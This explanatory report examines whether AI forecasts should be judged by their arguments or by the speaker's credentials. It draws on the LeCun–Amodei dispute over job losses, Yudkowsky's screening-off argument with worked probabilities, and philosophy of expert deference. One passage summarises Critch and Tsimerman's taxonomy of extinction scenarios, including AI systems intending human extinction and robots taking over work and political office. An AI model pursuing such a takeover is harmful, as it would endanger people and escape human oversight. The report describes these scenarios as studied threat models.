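# Judging AI forecasts by their arguments rather than by the speaker's credentials

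## What does it mean to judge a forecast by its argument?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence come from computer scientists, company executives, economists, mathematicians and bloggers, and their subjects range from next year's hiring to whether humanity survives. Most people who hear such a forecast cannot test it themselves, so they need another way to decide how far to believe it. One answer is that they should judge it by its reasoning and evidence, whatever the speaker studied. This report calls that principle the norm. The main alternative is deference, which means adopting another person's view because that person holds it, usually on the ground that he or she belongs to the right profession. The two often conflict in disputes about AI, and in the spring of 2026 one of the best-known researchers in the field publicly argued for deference.

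### The exchange of April 2026

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has forecast that AI could eliminate nearly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He describes the technology as a "general labour substitute for humans". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, replied on X that Amodei was wrong and knew "absolutely nothing" about what technological revolutions do to labour markets (Business Today, 2026, *Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing*). He added, "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic," referring to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him. LeCun said people should listen to economists who had spent their careers on the question.

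LeCun (2026) repeated the rule in a second post on 20 April, adding that Hinton understood even less about the subject than Amodei. This time he named the economists he had in mind: Philippe Aghion, Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee and David Autor.

Other users pushed back, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong* records some of their replies. One user quoted Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, who predicted in 1998 that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. LeCun answered that one mistake by one laureate does not make all economists wrong. That is true, but it doesn't show how often economists get such predictions right.

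Another user objected that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can replace human agency. This time LeCun replied with an argument. He wrote that technological progress has always made people more productive while displacing some professions, that it has never caused long-term mass unemployment, and that AI is no different. But he had just told everyone to ignore him on labour markets, so anyone who follows that advice to the letter has to disregard the argument, along with his claim that "Dario is wrong". His advice about whom to trust is less affected, because choosing an adviser is not itself a question in labour economics.

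The argument is worth keeping because even a listener with no economics can examine it. It depends on AI resembling steam power or the computer closely enough for their history to carry over, and a "general labour substitute" would not resemble them. The listener can see that the two men disagree on this point, although settling the disagreement is much harder.

### A Fields Medal and an essay on extinction

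LeCun complained that people listened to the wrong kind of expert. A few months later, a blogger complained about a prize that seemed to lend weight to an essay on a subject far from the winner's field.

In July 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal for work in number theory and geometry, including his part in proving the André-Oort conjecture (Quanta Magazine, *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, 2026). He had also written an essay with the Berkeley AI researcher Andrew Critch on how AI might kill everyone. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, Cohen's (2026) profile of him in the Wall Street Journal, mentions the prize first and the essay a few lines later. In *The AI Experts Who Couldn't Predict AI*, the pseudonymous blogger Grey Enlightenment objected that the media kept bringing up the medal "as if that somehow adds credibility to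 the article", and called it "irrelevant if the arguments are unconvincing".

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tries to answer people who hear that AI could cause human extinction and ask "But how?" It sorts such events into five categories: those nobody intended, and those intended by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. Critch and Tsimerman claim that these categories cover every case, and they tell a story for each. In the unintended case, robots win legal rights and take over most work, then political office. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels for machines, and most of the remaining humans starve. Critch and Tsimerman say that none of these outcomes is inevitable and that people can still prevent them.

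The claim that the categories cover everything is pure logic, so a reader can check it in a minute without knowing who wrote it. The stories depend on questions about politics and economics, such as whether governments would let farmland disappear while their citizens went hungry, and a proof in number theory gives its author no special standing on those. The blogger is therefore right about the medal, but the remark only helps readers who have already found the arguments unconvincing, and is no use to anyone still unsure about them.

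The blogger also suspected that name recognition had helped the essay get past the moderators of the preprint site that hosts it. The medal can't have been the cause, because the first version by Critch and Tsimerman is dated 15 July 2025, a year before the award. Tsimerman's earlier reputation might have helped, since he already held other major prizes. The essay itself also cites credentials, mentioning Bengio's Turing Award and Hinton's Turing Award and Nobel Prize in its list of related work.

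### Four things a listener may weigh

Both disputes ran together several things that are better kept apart.

The *argument* is the reasoning and evidence behind a forecast. A listener can in principle examine it without knowing where it came from. LeCun's appeal to the history of technology is an argument, and so is the chain of steps from robot rights to abandoned farms.

A *credential* is a degree, post, prize or field of study that someone offers as a reason to believe a speaker. Some credentials are more relevant to a question than others. The Turing Award is relevant to questions about how AI systems work but, by LeCun's own account, has little bearing on questions about employment. He compared a technology executive's grasp of labour economics to a Formula 1 team head's knowledge of thermodynamics. Even within AI, credentials match the question only loosely. *Thousands of AI Authors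 on the Future of AI* (2025), a large survey of AI researchers, starts from the premise that their familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses about its future, but cautions that their expertise is in AI research itself.

A *track record* is how a person's earlier, checkable forecasts turned out. People easily confuse it with a credential because both belong to the person, but an unknown blogger can have a better track record than a laureate. The user who brought up Krugman was setting a track record of only one forecast against a credential.

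Another consideration is the speaker's *interests*, meaning what he or she stands to gain if people believe the forecast. In May 2026 LeCun gave the news site Axios a second reason to ignore chief executives, saying they have a "vested interest" in making their own products look powerful (Angelo, 2026, *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*). LeCun has interests too, since he chairs his own AI company, AMI Labs. Tsimerman announced on receiving the medal that he was joining OpenAI, and he drew harsh criticism for the move, according to Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik*.

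Interests do not dictate what people say, however. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he and his colleagues saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, Fortune). Amodei has the same employer. Despite Fortune's headline, the two do not strictly contradict each other, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei was talking about a period that had years left to run.

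### The strong version, the moderate version and the rule of deference

On the *strong version* of the norm, the speaker's identity never matters. The listener ignores track record and interests as well as credentials, and judges only the argument. An anonymous note and a laureate's lecture deserve the same belief if they contain the same reasoning. This is attractive because a prize doesn't make a bad argument good, and nobody can dismiss a good argument because its author studied the wrong subject. But the strong version suits a listener who can check everything, which hardly anyone can do.

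On the *moderate version*, the speaker's identity matters only to the extent that the reader cannot check the argument. A reader who can follow every step should ignore the speaker's credentials, but one who can follow only half may rely on what is known about the speaker for the rest. So two people can properly give different weight to the same speaker on the same forecast. A labour economist needs to know little about Amodei's background, whereas a school-leaver choosing a degree may have little else to go on.

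LeCun's posts state the opposing rule, which is to defer to the field that covers the question. This rule takes little effort and works well where a field has settled the question. But it requires that one field cover the whole question and that its experts agree. Amodei's forecast combines a claim about what AI systems will be able to do with a claim about how employers will respond, and economists have professional standing only on the second. Economists also disagree about how AI will affect jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes the newsletter Platformer on a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, in which half expected AI to bring no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth.

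Even the five people LeCun names do not all agree. Brynjolfsson had told Fortune that many of Acemoglu's projections about AI and productivity puzzled him, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*. In July 2026 both nonetheless signed a short public statement that Brynjolfsson helped to organise. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it with more than 200 signatories, sixteen of them Nobel laureates. They warned of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution, with large-scale job displacement among the possible risks. Wong (2026), in *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*, lists LeCun among those who signed. By August Brynjolfsson thought a job apocalypse unlikely, though he expected effects on entry-level work, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse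 Is Unlikely* (2026). These positions are consistent, since an outcome can be improbable and still worth preparing for. But a listener who wants to adopt Brynjolfsson's opinion has to read him closely to see this, and by then is already weighing his reasoning.

The July statement is also awkward for the strong version. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reprints all four sentences of it. Silicon Canals points out that it contains no forecast of net employment and no timetable, and that its force comes from who signed it. The strong version requires ignoring the signatures, which leaves very little to assess. The moderate version at least lets a listener count them as a sign that many people who have studied the matter are worried. The economist John Cochrane ignored the names and criticized the content. He objected that policymakers would be acting "before they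 have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. A reader can weigh that objection without knowing that Cochrane works at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

### Appeals to authority and attacks on the speaker

Neither the appeal to authority nor the *ad hominem*, an attack on the person instead of the claim, is always a fallacy, though lists of fallacies usually include both. If either were always a fallacy, that would be enough to establish the strong version.

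Experts make mistakes, so an appeal to authority can't prove a claim, but it can be good evidence for one. If people with certain training answer a kind of question correctly more often than others do, learning their answer should raise a listener's confidence in it. This is why it makes sense to believe a doctor about a rash. The appeal goes wrong when the authority's expertise is in another field, as when someone cites a mathematician's Fields Medal to support a claim about the politics of farmland. It also goes wrong when a listener has found a specific flaw in the argument and someone cites the speaker's credentials instead of addressing the flaw.

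Whether an *ad hominem* argument works depends largely on its conclusion. LeCun would be wrong to conclude that Amodei's forecast is false because Amodei knows no labour economics, since ignorant people are sometimes right. He could reasonably conclude that Amodei's confidence alone gives nobody much reason to expect the job losses. Facts about the speaker matter more when a forecast rests on the speaker's word. If an executive reports that an unreleased model can already do a junior lawyer's work, outsiders cannot examine the model, so the executive's honesty and financial stake become part of the evidence. If the same executive reasons from public figures, the stake does not affect whether the inference is valid, though it may have influenced which figures he picked.

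### What sets forecasts apart

Forecasts can be settled to everyone's satisfaction, unlike many disputes between experts, because people can check the outcome when the date arrives. Krugman named a year, so a stranger could hold his prediction against him decades later.

This only works if the forecaster has said something definite. In a statement collected in *2025 in AI predictions*, Peter Wildeford thought it very likely that data centres drawing a gigawatt or more would be fully operating before mid-2026, which is easy to score. Another forecast in the collection is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will "more likely than not" arrive in 2026. Scoring that one requires agreement on what counts as AGI, and even then a single miss would prove little, since an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten. Only a run of such forecasts can show whether the forecaster's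 probabilities are accurate. The signatories of the July statement wrote that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years, and no outcome could show them wrong.

The larger difficulty is that Amodei's forecast allows up to five years, and students and governments have to make their choices before then. Anton Korinek, an economist who helped to organise the July statement, said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announcement that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Tsimerman has already acted on a forecast of his own. He told Quanta Magazine that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and he has stopped taking graduate students because he fears training them for careers that may not exist. Nobody can score that forecast in full before 2028. If it fails, some young people will have lost a supervisor unnecessarily, but if he had kept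 taking students until then and the forecast proved right, they would have lost years to that training.

Forecasts of extinction are especially hard to judge by their outcomes, because nobody would be left to score one that came true. Each year without catastrophe counts a little against forecasters who expected one soon, and hardly at all against those who said only that it could happen.

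## Why would a good argument make the speaker's credentials redundant?

A listener who knows only a forecaster's name and profession has to judge the forecast by those. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the dangers of AI, argued in 2007 that once the forecaster explains the reasoning, the credentials should add almost nothing. An argument from an eminent economist should then count for almost no more than the same argument from a student, although the obvious approach is to treat the economist's eminence as additional evidence. His essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, on the website Read the Sequences, bases this norm on probability theory.

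### Four speakers

Yudkowsky imagines a listener, Arthur, who hears surprising statements from four people. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, each make one about rocks without giving reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's statement is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%, which is sensible, since all he knows about either statement is who made it. David and Ernie each make a statement about physics and argue for it. David gives a detailed explanation with references, while Ernie's argument contains several leaps of faith. Both say they have no better explanation to give anyone. Arthur thinks David's statement is 90% likely to be true and Ernie's 10%.

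So far a credential and an argument have each moved Arthur by the same amount, but their effects differ once he asks for the information he is missing. Barry and Charles both give full technical cases, which are equally good, and the references check out. David and Ernie turn out to have much the same credentials (Yudkowsky leaves open whether they are both physicists or both clowns). Arthur should now see little difference between Barry and Charles, who were eighty percentage points apart before, but David should keep his lead over Ernie. Learning the arguments makes the credentials mostly redundant, but the reverse isn't true.

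Arthur can disregard credentials only if he understands the technical arguments, which would otherwise be "just impressive noises". He also needs each argument in full, which few forecasters give in an interview. Ernie's credentials stop mattering only because Arthur believes Ernie has given everything that persuaded him, including the authorities Ernie relied on.

### Sprinklers and dice

Yudkowsky explains the difference with an example. Suppose one fact alone would make a claim 90% likely and another alone would make it 9% likely. Someone who learns both cannot work out how likely the claim is from those two numbers, because that also depends on how the facts are connected.

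His example is a slippery pavement. A sprinkler runs for ten minutes at a time, and the pavement is slippery from a minute after it starts until just after it stops, so anyone who knows that the sprinkler is on should think the pavement 90% likely to be slippery. At night the sprinkler is on a tenth of the time, so anyone who knows only that it is night should say 9%. Someone who knows both that it is night and that the sprinkler is on should still say 90%, because night matters only by affecting whether the sprinkler is on, which this person already knows.

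The term for this is *screening off*: once the first fact is known, the second no longer changes the probability. In symbols, with the vertical bar read as "given",

P(slippery | night, sprinkler) = P(slippery | sprinkler).

It doesn't work the other way round. Someone who knows that it is night and then learns that the sprinkler is on should raise their estimate from 9% to 90%. Arthur found the same asymmetry between credentials and arguments.

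Yudkowsky draws the example as a chain of causes, night → sprinkler → slippery. He relies on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed how to work out from such a diagram which facts screen off which others. Learning the middle term of a chain removes the connection between its ends. The effect is reversed when the arrows point inwards, as they do from two dice to their total. If the first die shows 6, we learn nothing about the second. But if we also learn that the total is 7, the second die must show 1, so learning the total creates a connection between the dice.

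### From the truth to the expert's belief

For arguments and experts the chain is truth → argument → expert belief. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts notice those arguments and come to believe the claims. Somebody who hears only that an expert believes something can reason backwards along the chain: there is probably a good argument for it somewhere, so it is probably true. The argument has the same place here as the sprinkler had on the pavement, and once a listener knows how good it is, the expert's belief has nothing to add:

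P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

Credentials indicate how closely a speaker's beliefs follow the quality of the arguments. Barry's beliefs about rocks follow it closely and Charles's hardly at all, so Arthur is right to give Barry's bare assertions much more weight. When Arthur can inspect the arguments himself, he no longer needs to infer anything from what either of them believes.

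The philosopher Moti Mizrahi reaches a similar view through a definition in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*. Mizrahi counts something as an argument from expert opinion only when the listener's sole reason to believe the claim is that an expert believes it. Anyone with independent evidence can rely on that evidence instead of the expert.

Yudkowsky's next essay, *Hug the Query* (2007), extends the chain to direct observation, which makes even the argument redundant. In its example, the Wright brothers announce that their plane will fly, and Lord Kelvin, an eminent physicist, doubts that such machines can. People who compare reputations will side with Kelvin over two bicycle mechanics, but people who can follow the calculations will compare those instead. Yudkowsky suspects that Kelvin had no calculations, only disbelief. A spectator who watches the plane take off doesn't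 need the calculations either. Yudkowsky advises looking for evidence as close to the question as possible, because it screens off more distant evidence. He applies the same advice to arguments about who is more rational, since someone who can check the calculations doesn't need to settle them.

With a forecast, the reasoning and the evidence available now are as close to the question as anyone can get before the date arrives.

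### The same point in numbers

Yudkowsky's equation applies to a listener who knows exactly how good the argument is. A small calculation shows what happens to everybody else.

Suppose a listener gives a claim a prior probability of 0.5. A strong argument for the claim exists with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. An expert accepts the claim with probability 0.9 if the strong argument exists and 0.1 if it doesn't.

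Suppose the listener learns only that the expert accepts the claim. The expert would do so with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the claim is true and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 if it is false. The listener initially considered the claim equally likely to be true or false, so they should now give it a probability of 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.26) = 0.74.

Now suppose the listener instead has the strong argument and can see that it is strong. The probability that the claim is true is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80. Adding the expert's acceptance multiplies both the 0.8 and the 0.2 by 0.9, which gives 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.18), still 0.80. The 0.9 cancels because an expert who knows of a strong argument accepts the claim at the same rate whether it is true or false.

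A less skilled listener judges the strength of an argument correctly only 70% of the time, whether the argument is strong or weak. If this listener finds the argument strong, the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If the expert also accepts the claim, and the two make their mistakes independently, the probability rises to 0.51 ÷ (0.51 + 0.15), or about 0.77. The expert's agreement therefore adds 15 percentage points for this listener, but would add nothing for one who never misreads an argument.

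The same sums for other levels of skill, including the case where the expert rejects the claim, come out as follows.

| How often the listener judges arguments correctly | Listener finds the argument strong | ...and the expert accepts the claim | ...and the expert rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 90% (as good as the expert) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
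| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The strong version of the norm is right only for the bottom row. The other rows support the moderate version, because the expert's opinion counts for more as the listener's skill falls. In the last column, a listener at the 70% level finds an argument convincing but then hears that the expert rejects the claim. That listener should conclude that the claim is probably false, and even a listener as good as the expert should go back to fifty-fifty.

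These figures hold only if the expert and the listener make mistakes independently. If the expert goes wrong only on arguments that also fool the listener, the 0.77 falls to 0.725. Something like this could happen if the listener learned the subject from the expert's textbook and shared its blind spots.

They also depend on the 0.9, which is realistic only if experts are very good at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Mizrahi doubts that they are, because in experiments experts often did no better than novices at tasks that included forecasting. If an expert judged arguments correctly only 60% of the time, the expert's acceptance would raise the claim's probability from 0.5 to at most 0.56.

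### What the expert knows and the listener hasn't seen

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can do without authority altogether. Good authorities are more likely to know of any counter-evidence, and a listener can't make up for this by studying the evidence that a less informed speaker considered. The expert's belief then also depends on evidence that isn't in the argument the listener has read, so the argument no longer screens off the expert's authority.

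The effect is lopsided. Take the perfect listener from the table, who has checked a strong argument and stands at 0.80. Suppose that an expert who also knows the rest of the evidence would accept the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. If the expert accepts it, the listener should rise only to 0.86, but if the expert rejects it, the listener should fall to 0.33. An expert's agreement with a good argument is therefore worth little, and an expert's dissent is worth asking about. If a labour economist rejects an apparently sound argument that AI will destroy office jobs, the listener's next step is to find out what the economist knows. The economist's answer will be another argument, which the listener can examine in turn. (Speakers may also hold evidence back on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

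Yudkowsky also concedes that few arguments reduce to pure mathematics, and that it may take thirty years of experience to tell whether a particular step is a good one. He would believe a statement about probability slightly more if it came from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote classic work on the subject, than if he made it himself, because Jaynes's fifty more years of experience should count for something. He was still able to find a small error in one of Jaynes's books because, as he puts it, "algebra trumps authority". Algebra is about the best case for judging by arguments alone, since anyone who has learned it can check every line. An employment forecast includes steps that can't be checked this way, such as a guess at how quickly firms will reorganise around a new tool, and thirty years of experience might help in judging those.

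### Is the asymmetry built in?

Commenters on the essay raised a more basic objection. One said that rearranging a few words would produce an equally plausible argument that authority screens off evidence. On this view, Yudkowsky put the asymmetry between argument and authority into the diagram when he chose which way the arrows pointed, rather than deriving it.

The reader is right about the logic. The equation follows from the chain, but the essay supports the chain with little more than the remark that experts see the evidence and change their minds, to which Yudkowsky adds "In theory!" If the order is truth → expert belief → argument, the same rules make the argument redundant once the expert's belief is known. That order is plausible in some cases. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is in danger before being able to say why, and then look for reasons to write in the notes.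 A colleague who knows how worried the nurse is might learn little more from the notes. Some forecasters probably also start from a hunch and write the report afterwards, and the most useful thing to know about them is how their earlier hunches turned out.

Even so, the reversed chain does not hold where the listener can check the reasons. If the nurse's notes record a falling blood pressure, the reading is evidence about the patient's condition whatever led the nurse to write it down. A proof is valid even if its author believed the theorem for years before finding it. How far an argument can replace the speaker's credentials therefore depends less on whether the belief or the reasons came first than on whether the listener can check the reasons against facts.

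Other commenters pointed out that "argument" in the chain stands for two things, the reasoning that convinced the expert and the reasoning that the expert passed on. Only the reasoning that convinced the expert screens off the expert's belief, and experts often publish only a small part of it. One commenter argued that so many observations bear on global warming that people who try to check the evidence for themselves will do worse than people who try to decide which authority to trust.

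Yudkowsky answered that people tend to give authority too much credit when they could partly evaluate the arguments, and that relying more on argument is the wiser general habit. The commenter was not sure there was an overall bias in either direction. Psychologists have since gathered some evidence on how people weigh a speaker against a message.

### How people combine the speaker and the message

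*Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) starts from a situation more common than Arthur's, in which the listener hears a report of evidence but can't inspect the evidence itself. Whether the listener gets the report depends on both whether the claim is true and whether the source is reliable, so both arrows point to the report, as in the dice example. Knowing that a journal is reliable doesn't help us judge whether a particular drug is safe, but once the journal has reported on the drug, its reliability affects how strongly we should believe that the drug is safe.

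This model predicts that strength of evidence and reliability of source should multiply each other's effects instead of adding up. It also predicts that a source the listener doesn't fully trust can move the listener only so far, however good the evidence it reports. Suppose that a listener thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true and its source is 60% likely to be reliable, and that an unreliable source would make the same report half the time whether or not the claim was true. Even a report of conclusive evidence then raises the listener's confidence in the claim to only 80%. The same kind of limit applies to an executive's report about an unreleased model.

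In their first experiment, Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales four short dialogues each. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because he has read of experiments that found no side effects. The researchers varied whether Dave had read of one experiment or fifty, and whether he had read about them in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address that promised exciting news. The other dialogues concerned a genetically modified crop, the release date of a games console and a dress in a shop. The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the person hearing the claim should be.

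Both the source and the amount of evidence affected the ratings, but the source made the larger difference. Its F value, which compares the differences a factor makes with the ordinary scatter in the ratings, was 247.72, against 101.71 for the amount of evidence. This doesn't show that people care more about sources than about evidence in general, because a leading journal and a junk email are about as far apart as sources can be. The two factors also multiplied each other's effects, as predicted, with strong evidence from a reliable source getting especially high ratings. This interaction was small by comparison, with an F value of 7.91.

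The second experiment measured participants' own beliefs. Hahn and colleagues asked 120 Cardiff undergraduates how strongly they believed that a fictional energy drink would increase their energy, first after reading a slogan and again after reading a longer message. The message came from either an independent consumer watchdog or a junk email. The strong version gave ingredients and test results, the weaker one gave testimonials from athletes, and the very weak one focused on the drink's bubbles and name.

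The source made a clear difference only for the weaker message, with the testimonials, which shifted beliefs more when it came from the watchdog. Hahn and colleagues found no significant difference between the watchdog and the junk email for the test results or the bubbles. The interaction was again significant, though its printed F value of 16.16 looks like a misprint for 6.16, the value implied by their follow-up tests of the source. Average belief after the watchdog's strong message was 7.6 out of 10, in line with the predicted ceiling, although Hahn and colleagues note that people often avoid the ends of a scale.

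The result for the strong message doesn't establish screening off. The students who read the test results didn't seem to care who had sent them, but they couldn't check those results, and the sender of a junk email can invent a laboratory as easily as a testimonial. Hahn and colleagues' model would let the students discount the email's figures for that reason. With groups of twenty students, the test could also have missed a modest difference.

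A speaker's reasons can also change what a listener thinks of the speaker. Hahn and colleagues cite their other work on faint praise, in which a referee who writes only that James is punctual and polite can make him seem less suitable for a university place. The size of the effect depends on how expert the referee seems, because readers expect a knowledgeable referee to mention something better and take its absence as evidence against him. Similarly, if Ernie calls a weak argument his best, that is a sign that he has no stronger one. A distinguished economist who backs a forecast with poor reasons may leave a careful listener less convinced than if the economist had given no reasons.

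Seven years later Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The appeal to expert opinion*, tested numerical predictions for the case where an expert gives only a verdict. Their model represents a source by its expertise and trustworthiness. An expert source holds accurate beliefs, an inexpert one holds random beliefs, and an untrustworthy one says the opposite of what it believes. In two experiments, participants read dialogues between two characters and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly one of them should believe a claim, before and after hearing the expert's opinion. Harris and colleagues fed the first ratings into the model, compared its predictions with the final ratings, and called the ratings "broadly consistent" with the model.

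According to Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, the models that Harris and colleagues and a later researcher tested accounted for 85–90% of the variation between the average answers in different conditions. That is a close fit, but averages can hide a good deal of disagreement between individuals. Harris and colleagues also adjusted some of the model's numbers to suit the data, which makes a close fit easier to get.

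Young and de‐Wit made no such adjustments in their study. They added political bias to the model and tested it on 145 British participants, after excluding 79 who had failed attention or memory checks. In each dialogue, Anne doesn't know whether a government policy is good, and James tells her what he has heard about it from a source such as the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker. The source might favour the government, the opposition or neither. Across the twelve combinations of source and verdict, the average answer was always within 0.10 of the model's prediction on a scale from 0 to 1.

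So people combine a speaker's reliability with the content of a message in roughly the way the probability model requires, at least in short fictional scenes that spell out who the source is. The research provides much less evidence about Yudkowsky's equation, because James never gives Anne a reason for the verdict and Dave's listener can't look up the fifty experiments. A proper test would need participants who could check the whole argument and who learned only afterwards whether a professor or a teenager had written it.

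People don't always give experts extra weight, even on economic questions, which LeCun wanted left to economists. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* (2020) reports that participants gave economists' opinions no more weight than the general public's on two economic issues in one study and on five in another. When the researchers first lowered participants' confidence in their own knowledge, even on unrelated topics, participants revised their beliefs more in response to experts than to lay people. The researchers suggest that people neglect experts partly because they think they know more than they do.

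In the worked example, suppose listeners judge arguments correctly 70% of the time but believe that they never misread one. When they find the argument strong, they will give the claim a probability of 0.80 whatever the expert thinks. That is close to the correct probability of 0.77 if the expert accepts the claim, but far above the correct probability of 0.32 if the expert rejects it.

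## Can a listener without training judge an expert's argument?

Under the moderate version of the norm, listeners should rely on what they know about a speaker only where they cannot check the argument. Several philosophers think that a novice, meaning someone without the training to settle a question alone, can almost never check it. If they are right, most people who follow the moderate version will end up doing what LeCun advises, which is to find the right experts and believe them.

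### Believing without the reasons

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short". Even with more time, he may lack the ability to follow the case for relativity, judging by his struggles with first-year calculus.

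Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something because an expert does. A listener can have good reasons for a belief by having good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for it, even if the listener has not done the research, could not do it, cannot judge how good the expert's evidence is and does not understand it. Anyone who denies this has to call most beliefs in a complex society irrational and accept that people become less rational as their society learns more.

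Hardwig argues that a novice who questions an expert may hit on a devastating objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell that it is devastating. He concludes that novices should let the expert dispose of their objections, and may have to accept that an objection is bad "even though it still seems good". He thinks people who insist on thinking everything through for themselves will end up with crude and untested beliefs.

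Experts are in much the same position within their own fields. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Under the strong version of the norm, listeners would have to check the whole argument behind every forecast, which those physicists could not do for their own paper.

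Hardwig allows some exceptions. Novices may refuse to defer if they have grounds to think that an expert is biased, lying or bowing to pressure from colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to novices than to other experts, who can test the argument whatever the speaker's motives. When experts disagree, he grants that the novice has no method for deciding and must suspend judgment or, if that is impossible, form a belief on a basis that is not rational. Many forecasts about AI fall under this last exception, since economists are divided over AI's effect on jobs.

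### Instruments that are right 80% and 60% of the time

Hardwig says deferring is rational. Michael Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, adds that not deferring often makes people less accurate. He compares three strategies for an ordinary person facing a public controversy. Under "credulity", the person adopts the view most experts hold. Under "skepticism", the person gives up on finding the answer. Under "critical thinking", the person gathers the arguments from all sides and assesses them, giving no weight to who endorses them. Critical thinking is close to the strong version of the norm, and introductory textbooks recommend it. Yet few people would tell a friend with chronic stomach pains to ignore the doctors and work out a diagnosis.

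Huemer compares two measuring instruments, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Someone who can use only one should use the first, even if the second is their own eyes. He argues that when experts agree, people who think the issue through gain nothing if they reach the same view and are probably wrong if they reach a different one. When experts disagree, people have reason to distrust any firm opinion they form, because better-informed people have not been able to settle the question.

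Huemer gives the example of a student who has passed a course in critical thinking, studied a philosophical controversy carefully and reached a conclusion. Few professors would adopt that conclusion on the student's word. If the student's method is too unreliable to convince the professor, Huemer does not see why it should convince the student.

A listener can usually hear the expert and also look at the argument, whereas the comparison with instruments assumes that only one can be used. If the two instruments make their mistakes independently, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand, they are right 86% of the time when they agree. When they disagree, the better one is right 73% of the time. The weaker instrument never overturns the better one, but it changes how far to trust it, which matters because a forecast is a matter of degree. If both indicate that a profession will survive,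 the chance that it won't is 14%. If the weaker one disagrees, the chance is 27%, and a school-leaver might reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second.

Huemer considers a compromise of this kind and rejects it. He argues that a novice's own impression should count for very little against the opinions of many experts, and that people are tempted to give it far too much weight. The experiments on feelings of ignorance suggest that this temptation is real. His first reason is weaker when experts are split, because their opinions then largely cancel out and leave less to outweigh the novice's impression.

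He also makes exceptions, because critical thinking may be the novice's best chance when the experts have a bias that ordinary people lack, or have not seriously tried to weigh the arguments. According to the blog post *critical thinking* (2020), he concedes in the published version of his essay that people need their own judgment to identify the experts, so he rules out critical thinking only for judging the issue itself. Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, replied that credulity is reasonable only if it includes critical thinking. The outcome then depends on how well a novice can tell which expert to believe.

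### Goldman's novice

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its standard form. A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other and cannot become an expert himself before he has to decide. Scientists can judge other scientists by comparing the others' opinions with their own, but the novice has no opinions in the field that he trusts enough to compare. Goldman asks whether he can still have good reason to believe one of them more than the other.

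He lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who judge experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records.

Goldman explains why arguments are hard to use by dividing the statements in them into esoteric and exoteric ones. *Esoteric* statements belong to the field, and the novice cannot tell whether they are true, either because he does not understand them or because he has no way to check them. He can check *exoteric* statements himself. If an economist says that a statistical model of wages shows AI making junior staff more valuable, her statement is esoteric for most people. If she says that a certain bank hired more graduates this year than last, anyone can look it up. Esoteric statements usually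 make up a large part of an expert's case. The novice is also badly placed to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, and the rival expert will usually dispute that as well.

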